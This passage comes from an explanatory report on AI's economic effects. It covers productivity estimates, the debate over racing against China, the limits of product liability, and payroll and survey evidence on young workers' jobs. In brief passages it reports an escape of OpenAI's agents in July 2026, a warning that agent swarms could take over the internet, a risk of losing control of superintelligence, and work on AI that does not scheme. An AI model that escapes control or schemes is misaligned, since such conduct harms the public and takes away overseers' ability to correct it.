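| 27% (Acemoglu) | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 64% (newer experiments) | 1.7% | 7.2% |

*Productivity gain over ten years*

The higher saving multiplies the result by 2.4, while making every exposed task profitable multiplies it by 4.3. The share of tasks worth automating therefore matters more here than how much AI helps with each task. That share depends on the price and reliability of AI and on the cost of changing a firm, the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It is also very uncertain, because Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, not language models, and the 19.9 percent exposure figure dates from GPT-4. According to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), researchers rarely estimate such inputs directly.

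A small productivity gain does not guarantee a small effect on jobs. If the share of tasks roughly matches the share of labour, Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI would save about 1.2 percent of all labour over ten years. The inputs in the bottom right of the table imply about 13 percent. That figure is within the range of Amodei's unemployment forecast, although it covers ten years and ignores any new work that people would find.

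### What the view implies for AI research and racing

Narayanan takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but does not think this would suddenly put everyone out of work. A new medical treatment would still need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and firms would still have to reorganise. But he and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

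In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard competition that erodes safety as an old problem with familiar remedies. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and airlines all cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost of the resulting harm. Among developers of driverless cars, they point out, Waymo was the most careful and became the market leader, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. They concede that these remedies work less well when harm is hard to trace to a product, as with social media. Their analysis excludes military AI.

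People who hold this view would regulate AI mainly where people use it, sector by sector, because they think most of the risk comes from deployment rather than development. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a problem for this approach, because rules on how hospitals or banks use AI would not have prevented it.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They would rather strengthen society's defences, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software, than restrict access to models, since freely downloadable ones are only months behind the best. But this requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they admit that the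 US government has not been good at any of these. The same weakness matters for jobs, because a government that is slow to remove obstacles to AI may also be slow to help people who lose their jobs to AI.

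## The view that developers should keep competing

People who want AI companies to keep competing make three arguments. The first is that China will take the lead if democratic countries slow down. The second is that customers and courts already punish companies for unsafe products, and that delay keeps useful products from people who need them. The third is that a careful company in the lead can get its rivals to copy its precautions.

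Few people make all three arguments. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, makes the first two. He dismisses Anthropic's safety campaign as a way to burden smaller competitors with rules they cannot afford. Amodei thinks that AI is dangerous but that Anthropic should still build it. He makes the first and third arguments, but denies that the threat of lawsuits is enough to keep AI safe.

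### Rivalry with China

In June 2026 Sacks said the US was six to nine months ahead of China and warned that overregulation could lose it that lead, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Two months later he attacked the idea of a federal regulator, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that new models would wait in line for approval while China "will not adopt the same constraints", as quoted by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

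Kahn replies that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's, and that the US won the Cold War while it had fairly strict rules on making and moving nuclear material. The second example is stronger, since labelling rules do little to slow the training of a frontier model.

In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected only to what they wanted from the government, which included an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". This fits poorly with his warnings about China. If the lead is only six to nine months, a voluntary slowdown by the two companies could use it up just as a compulsory one could. Sacks could answer that other American companies would carry on, and that the two could speed up again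 if China came close. Still, his case against a regulator seems to depend at least as much on distrust of concentrated power as on concern about China.

Amodei draws a different conclusion from the same rivalry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but he called building it too fast "reckless". His plan to gain time still includes keeping advanced chips from China. Quartz quotes him as writing in January that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

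It is less clear that the US is far enough ahead for Amodei's plan. He thinks an extra year or two of work on *alignment*, making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of six to nine months would be too short for that, so export controls would have to lengthen it or China would have to slow down as well. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the work would take many years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, therefore wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He accepts the rivalry argument only as a last resort. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

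The main reply to the argument is that a lead is worth little if no one can control the system the leader builds. How much this matters depends on the size of the risk. Suppose that if the US races, it is certain to build superintelligence first but has a 30 percent chance of losing control of it. If it slows down, its own risk of losing control falls to 10 percent, but there is a 40 percent chance that China builds superintelligence first, with a 30 percent risk.

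| | US races | US slows down |
|---|---|---|
| US is first and keeps control | 70% | 54% |
| China is first and keeps control | 0% | 28% |
| Nobody keeps control | 30% | 18% |

*Chance of each outcome, with invented figures*

On these figures, someone who thinks a future led by China would be as bad as losing control should want the US to race, while someone who thinks it would be at least 57 percent as good as a future led by the US should want the US to slow down. But if racing carried a 50 percent risk, as Christiano's "coin flip" suggests, it would leave only a 50 percent chance of the best outcome, and slowing down would be better even for someone who saw nothing good in a Chinese lead. If Amodei is right that the US can slow down without losing its lead, slowing down is better in every case.

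The example treats China as a fixed danger, which some critics want to change. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, urged the two countries to make safety a shared priority just before their presidents met in September. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a joint slowdown would require much more cooperation. Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent if there are only a few years to reach a deal on AI. The US offered to put atomic weapons under international control in 1946, but the plan collapsed within a year, and the US and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

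### Markets, courts and the cost of delay

Sacks thinks companies already have good reason to be careful, because product liability law makes them pay for injuries caused by their defective products. In September he told them, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," in a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. He also said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

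The argument works well for ordinary accidents. A company that expects to pay $10 million in damages for an accident has reason to spend $5 million preventing it, and no official has to tell it how. Insurers can add to the pressure by charging careless companies more. Customers add to it too, since a bank will not buy an agent that might send money to the wrong account. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the commercial case at the White House, saying that "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

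Lawmakers can also make liability stricter without requiring anyone to approve models in advance. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply strict liability to software sold on its own, Constantin reports. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

The other half of the argument is that waiting could do harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about the cures, even a short delay could lead to many deaths. So far this is a forecast, and in August he conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they "haven't yet delivered" on their big promises.

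Delaying better models by a year would delay a cure by about a year at most, whereas a large enough catastrophe could prevent the cure altogether. But people could die during the delay whom an earlier cure would have saved. The medical argument therefore seems to be a good reason to keep any slowdown short and to keep using existing models in research, but not to accept a serious risk of catastrophe.

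Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The average loss to the world is $100 billion. The developer can lose no more than it owns, so its shareholders' average loss is only $10 billion, and they have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. The remaining $90 billion is a *hazard externality*, the part of the risk from a developer's speed that falls on everyone else. Insurance does not close the gap, because a policy pays only up to its limit. Liability would also fail after a disaster that killed most people, because nobody would be left to sue.

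In September Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He based this on the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which did very little economic damage, but he worries that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. A court that made OpenAI pay for all the damage from the escape would have awarded little. Damages depend on the harm already done, so they give a company little reason to fix a fault that could cause a disaster but hasn't yet.

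Investors do not seem to provide the missing discipline. Basu reports that Anthropic warned them in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while describing a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Companies list even remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning may be weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. But Anthropic evidently did not think it would scare away buyers.

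Liability still has some use. Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep it and add regulation. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo, though no admirer of Sacks, agrees that liability is a key issue, because he thinks technology companies have spent 25 years leaving other people to pay for the harm the companies do.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei's answer to commercial pressure is what he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes it as showing that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread them. For example, other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports can help the public judge the whole industry. He does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

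Amodei's most detailed example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits say they chose it because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

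Competition for researchers could plausibly lead companies to copy each other's safety practices, because good researchers are scarce. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. A company willing to pay that much for one person has a strong reason to adopt a safety practice that costs less and attracts several. But a practice that delayed a major release by six months could cost far more than a few researchers are worth, and hiring pressure alone would probably not persuade a rival to copy it.

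There is little evidence for this mechanism. Amodei does not name a practice that spread this way, and a company can show interest in X without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise X because they think it will help them get hired, which would mislead the rivals who hear about it. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at several companies do not show that Anthropic's example was the cause, because all of them faced pressure from regulators. In a recent case, Anthropic committed to outside evaluators in September, and later that month six companies signed a White House accord calling for them. But the president had asked for the accord, so it is weak evidence that hiring spread the practice.

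Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has a tension. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field", because each strong model Anthropic releases gives its competitors something to beat. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and in November it delayed training its next model. He thinks its record supports the strategy, despite "many mistakes".

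He adds in a footnote that a company can still influence others from behind the leader, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues from this that if Anthropic can run the race to the top from second place, its safety mission does not require it to be first. In his view, Anthropic's lead spurs others towards superintelligence, and the safety standards gained in return are "woefully inadequate". Karpf, who studies technology and politics, believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing.

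Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants people to leave the race rather than try to improve it. His open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026 in Transformer, a publication about AI, was addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had played down warnings about AI for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He asked his readers to think honestly about whether they wanted a part in work that could bring humanity closer to disaster.

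Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. Each American company also claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally, and they cannot all be right. He thinks none of these companies is ready to build it safely, and neither is the US or China.

He grants that there are "real reasons" to stay, because employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. People who share the same fear can disagree about whether to stay. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and some of his colleagues publicly endorsed the warning but kept their jobs (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

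Whether leaving helps depends largely on who takes the departing researchers' jobs. If a company replaces a careful researcher with an equally able but less careful one, development goes just as fast with less attention to safety. But if enough people leave, or credibly threaten to, the company may have to change to keep the rest. This would be Amodei's hiring mechanism in reverse. Because it would require many people to act together, researchers face a collective action problem much like their employers'.

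Bengio offers them an alternative in LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop AI that does not scheme and that obeys human safety instructions. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and he says there is a plan to raise billions more. For comparison, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about a day. LawZero does not need to match the companies' sales, but it may need much of their computing power to show that its methods work on the most capable models.

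## Has AI begun to displace workers?

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, US unemployment is far below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei thinks possible by 2030. The rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

The best evidence of displacement concerns people in their early twenties. Several studies find that employment in this age group has fallen behind in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Their estimates of the gap differ, and nobody has shown how much of it AI caused.

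### Young workers on American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They kept only firms that appear in every month, so that a firm joining or leaving ADP would not look like hiring or firing. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of which tasks a language model could help with, and divided them into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are among the more exposed, while cleaners and manual labourers are among the least.

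Across all ages, they found no widespread displacement. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

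| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three less exposed groups | 100 | 110 |
| Two more exposed groups | 100 | 89 |

*Employment of workers aged 22 to 25, with November 2022 set at 100*

If the more exposed occupations had kept pace, they too would have reached 110. They are 21 points short, or 19 percent of 110, which is the study's headline figure. About half of that gap comes from growth in other occupations, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs disappeared. That growth also made up for most of the loss, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

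The gap has widened since the first version of the study. On the same measure, it was 15 percent in July 2025.

The fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI seems to come from reduced hiring. Young people in these occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, as did workers across the whole labour market, but employers took on fewer newcomers. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

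How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. In occupations where people hand over unusually many tasks (one standard deviation above average), employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The association weakens with age. Working through tasks with Claude has no such association for young workers, and is associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

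One possible reason is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and less good at what they learn on the job, and new graduates have much less on-the-job knowledge than colleagues with 20 years' experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge. But that pattern is no longer statistically significant once they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, so it may only reflect a weak job market for graduates in general.

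Pay has hardly changed. Base salaries moved similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI, although these figures exclude bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### How far to trust the 19 percent

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and do not claim that AI caused the employment gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new version of their study, they add that no single study should settle the matter.

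The gap started to open too early for ChatGPT to have started it. During the pandemic, young people's employment held up much better in exposed occupations, many of which people could do from home. That advantage peaked in mid-2020 and then shrank. From the peak to June 2026, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The first 13 points only undid the pandemic boom, and by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, the two groups were back where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The other 17 points took the exposed occupations well below that level, which counts against a return to normal after the pandemic as the whole explanation. But whatever was already reducing employment in these occupations before ChatGPT may have continued after November 2022.

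Education makes the result harder to interpret because exposed occupations employ more graduates. In the least exposed fifth, graduates make up no more than 35 percent of the workforce in any occupation. Without adjustment, young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference halved to 9 points and was only weakly statistically significant.

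Something other than AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Alternatively, AI may hurt graduates because it does what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two numbers as a range. The similar gap they found in occupations with few graduates supports a role for AI. In those occupations, the most exposed jobs lost young workers while the least exposed gained them.

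The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths for 2022 to 2024 is 2 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with differences of 21 and 23 points. They diverge mainly in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed jobs. Some of the divergence may come from the Census Bureau's recent changes to how it weights the survey for immigration.

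ADP's sample contains few very small firms, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small companies outside it. The 19 percent figure therefore looks plausible for office industries but too high for the economy as a whole.

### What other data on young people show

Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, they divided occupations into three groups by exposure and averaged the figures over 12 months to smooth out noise. Among workers aged 20 to 24, the share in the most exposed group fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025.

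That is a fall of about 5%, much smaller than in the payroll data. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that even if everyone behind the decline had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. They also agree that layoffs are not the cause. Instead, young people entering the labour force became less likely to go straight into an exposed occupation.

The survey behind the unemployment figures records an unemployed person's last occupation, not the one they are looking for. A computer science graduate who cannot find programming work and last had a summer job in a shop would count as an unemployed shop assistant. Researchers at SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, found that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points among the least exposed. The way the survey records occupations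 makes this finding less reassuring, because people who never got into an exposed occupation are missing from the first figure and may be inflating the second.

Job advertisements avoid this problem because they show what employers want. In another Dallas Fed study, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry in Texas. By early 2025, advertisements had fallen by about 8 percent more for occupations in which AI could automate an extra 10 percentage points of tasks. Ten points is a big difference on this measure, which scores medical records technicians at only about 5 percent. They estimate that AI reduced the total number of online job advertisements in Texas by 2.6 percent in 2025. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* reports no significant effect on the total number of advertisements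 firms place, but notes that firms may be advertising less for some occupations and more for others.

For new graduates, the answer depends on the measure used. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined unemployment from June to August 2026, which they reasoned might be the first summer when enough employers were using AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result.

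*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. These losses may not show in the unemployment rate for all graduates, because a software graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, and a fall in a few subjects may have little effect on the average.

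### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. Higher rates would explain the gap only if occupations exposed to AI were more sensitive to them than other occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed occupations are generally less sensitive, because industries such as construction react strongly to interest rates and have little exposure to AI. When the researchers compared occupations with similar sensitivity, the 18-point difference hardly changed.

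They acknowledge that this test may miss the effect of higher interest rates on office work, because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Tucker, a Census Bureau economist, found a 12.4 percent relative decline for workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that rates affect employment overall but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

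Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, which may explain some of the trouble in software but cannot explain a similar pattern elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no change in the gap when they removed computer occupations from the data, and only a slightly smaller gap when they removed technology firms.

Offshoring is harder to test, because payroll records do not show whether a job moved to another country. However, jobs that people can do from home are usually easier to send abroad. Remote work could also hurt beginners directly, since it is harder to train someone who is not in the room. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked at occupations that people mostly cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Young people's employment in these occupations also grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, so it is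 unlikely that offshoring or remote work fully explains the slower growth.

Other economists give remote work a larger role. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll data and still found a link, so the disagreement seems to come from the difference in data. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that graduate unemployment in summer 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work.

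A simpler possible explanation is that few people are losing their jobs and few employers are hiring, which makes it hard to get a first job. The effect may be greater in exposed occupations, because more people enter them after university, at 22 or later. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, report that young workers in exposed jobs suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Atkinson and Yamco also looked at past business cycles, but concluded that the recent fall was not typical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, where people start work earlier.

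No single rival cause explains the gap well, but several together could account for much of it. A Brookings review of the research calls the evidence "inconclusive" and says it is premature to claim harm to particular groups. The review seems right that the cause is uncertain, but its doubt about the harm itself is harder to accept, since young people in several exposed occupations are clearly finding fewer openings, whatever the reason.

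### Danish firms that use AI and firms that do not

If AI is the cause, firms that use it should have cut back more than firms that do not. The payroll study could not check this because ADP removes firms' names from the data. It could only compare states. The declines were steepest in the states where people use Claude most, but those states may differ in many other ways.

Denmark has better records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists and software developers. With the help of the national statistics office, they linked the answers to monthly tax records of pay and hours. They then used *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes in outcomes for people and workplaces that took up AI with changes for similar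 ones that did not.

Simply comparing the pay of chatbot users and non-users would be misleading. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After its release, their pay and hours changed no differently from other workers'. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction, even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

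Young people's share of employment fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the US. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates leave room for an extra fall of at most a third of a percentage point at those workplaces, which make up about 43 percent of the total. AI use could therefore explain a decline of at most:

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

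The share actually fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 percent, so employers' adoption of chatbots explains less than a quarter of the decline and quite possibly none of it.

This is the strongest evidence against the view that AI is behind the drop in entry-level jobs, but comparing firms that use chatbots with firms that don't can miss some jobs lost to AI. Suppose a Danish bank that has not adopted chatbots stops hiring trainees because its managers expect AI to do the work in two years. The trainee jobs would be lost because of AI, but the bank would count as a non-user, and its reduced hiring would make the users look better by comparison. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such "anticipatory hiring freezes" as one possible reason for the overall decline.

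The Danish study's data also end in December 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot. In the US, much of the widening came later. Agents could affect hiring in ways that chatbots did not, and the study could not have measured those effects.

### What "no significant effect" rules out

The Budget Lab at Yale University regularly checks US employment data for signs of AI's effects. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. It also found no clear change in the mix of occupations coinciding with AI's arrival.

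This is consistent with the payroll study, which also found no widespread displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, so even a large drop in their employment barely affects a comparison that covers all ages.

Survey results also call for care because their estimates have a margin of error. This is usually stated as a *95 percent confidence interval*, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data. Researchers report no significant effect if the range includes zero, but a wide range that includes zero can also include a serious loss of jobs.

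Meng and Chen used the Current Population Survey to make their own version of Yale's comparison, covering early 2022 to early 2026. They estimate that employment grew about 1 percent more in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. The confidence interval runs from about 5 percent less growth to about 8 percent more, so the American results are still compatible with a relative loss of up to about 5 percent in exposed occupations.

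To judge whether 5 percent is a lot, Meng and Chen needed to know how large the effect could be. In surveys since late 2024, American workers have reported using AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their total working hours, so an hour of AI use saves a little over 20 minutes. Meng and Chen considered an extreme case in which employers turn all of the saved time into job cuts. By a rough conversion of their numbers, employment in exposed occupations would fall by about 4.5 percent relative to other occupations.

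On Meng and Chen's scale, the response would be 0.36 if employers had converted every saved hour into lost jobs. The data are compatible with responses up to 0.39, so they don't rule this out. They are also compatible with AI having increased employment in exposed occupations.

The margin is small, and they warn that they made several choices after seeing results. They also had to assume that AI use rises in proportion to exposure, which they could not verify. When they ran many more simulations of one variant, its result no longer ruled out the extreme case. A slightly better survey might still rule it out.

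Even if the 2.2 percent of working hours that workers report saving with AI translated fully into job cuts, the US would lose about 3.5 million of its roughly 160 million jobs. With unemployment at 4.0 percent, most of those people would have had to find other work or stop looking. But this estimate counts only time saved by people who still have jobs. If software replaces an entire customer service team, nobody is left to report the hours saved, so actual displacement could be higher than 3.5 million.

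Both studies report no significant effect, but the Danish one is better evidence that the effect was small, at least up to the end of 2024, because it rules out a wider range of effects. Meng and Chen calculate from the Danish result that at most about a third of the time saved could have turned into lost jobs for young workers, if workers whose employers encouraged them to use AI saved as much time as other users.

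### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Layoff announcements seem to offer more direct evidence. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US job cuts that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, including about 1,200 in the final month. That averages about 5,000 a month, or about a third of one percent of the more than 1.5 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

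The count of layoffs attributed to AI relies on the reasons companies give, and companies have motives to misstate them. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell shareholders that AI has made it more efficient. Another may have replaced staff with software but keep quiet to avoid bad publicity. A third may cut jobs to pay for data centres, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs even though it isn't doing the work. Some of these distortions raise the count and others lower it, and nobody knows which is largest.

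Layoff announcements also leave out people who were never hired, and they seem to make up most of those affected so far. The announcements are more useful for identifying which fields to examine. Goldman sees the clearest effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, and reported in October that the effects had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services. This broadly fits the payroll data.

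AI has also created jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the 208,000 cuts with 319,000 additional construction jobs building data centres. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake, because the first totals cuts announced over three and a half years, while the second is Goldman's estimate of how far construction employment is now above its trend. A laid-off graphic designer is also unlikely to become an electrician in Texas, and many of the construction jobs will end when the data centres are finished.

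Goldman expects the present market, with little hiring and little firing, to last only about another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers they no longer needed because of automation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

If Briggs is right, today's low unemployment is a poor guide to what will happen in the next recession. The cause of job losses would also be harder to identify then, because both falling sales and AI would be putting people out of work.

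## Will displaced workers find other work?

Displacement need not cause lasting unemployment. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software may find another, and a school-leaver who cannot get into accounting may train as a nurse. But enough employers must still need people after AI has taken over some of the work, and people must have enough time to move into new work.

### How automation affects demand for labour

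Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model (*Automation and New Tasks*, 2019), a firm gives each task to labour or to capital (machines and software), whichever is cheaper.

The tasks can be pictured as a line, starting with those that suit machines best. Machines do every task up to a point called I, and people do the rest, up to the end of the line at N. The line always has a length of 1, so if I is 0.4 and N is 1, people do 60 percent of the tasks. Automation moves I up. New tasks that people do better than machines move N up, and old tasks drop off the start of the line.

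Labour's share of income, the part of the value of output that goes to wages, is then:

labour's share = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − Γ) ÷ Γ) × (cost of capital ÷ cost of labour)^(1 − σ)]

Γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that people do, and σ (sigma) measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another. Γ and both costs allow for how productive people and machines are. When σ is 1, the costs drop out and Γ equals N − I, so labour's share equals the share of tasks that people do.

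Suppose a firm's output is worth 100 and people do 60 percent of the tasks, so the firm pays 60 in wages. AI then takes over another 10 percent of the tasks, leaving people with 50 percent. This *displacement effect* alone would cut the wage bill to 50. But automation also lowers the firm's costs, so it can produce more, and it needs people for the tasks that machines cannot do. This is the *productivity effect*. Demand for labour grows only if output rises above 120, the point at which the wage bill is back to 60. The firm would pay 55 in wages if output rose to 110, and 65 if it rose to 130.

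New tasks add to the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *reinstatement effect*. If output is 110 and a new task brings labour's share of it back to 60 percent, the wage bill rises to 66, which is more than at the start.

Their appendix also shows how cheap machines must be for automation alone to help workers. When σ is 1 and the amounts of capital and labour are fixed, automating a little more work raises demand for labour only if:

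ln(cost of using people ÷ cost of using machines) > 1 ÷ labour's share

With a labour share of 60 percent, automating a task raises demand for labour only if people cost more than about 5.3 times as much as machines at that task. A machine that does the task for half the cost of a person saves the firm money but reduces demand for labour. The threshold is this high because the calculation assumes a fixed amount of capital. Over time, higher profits attract investment, and the extra machines make the people who work with them more valuable.

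Acemoglu and Restrepo worry less about highly capable machines than about "so-so technologies", which replace people but save little money. Their example is automated customer service. An AI system could start out so-so and then improve. Improvement at a task that machines already do raises output without displacing more people, so the harm to workers could be greatest early on.

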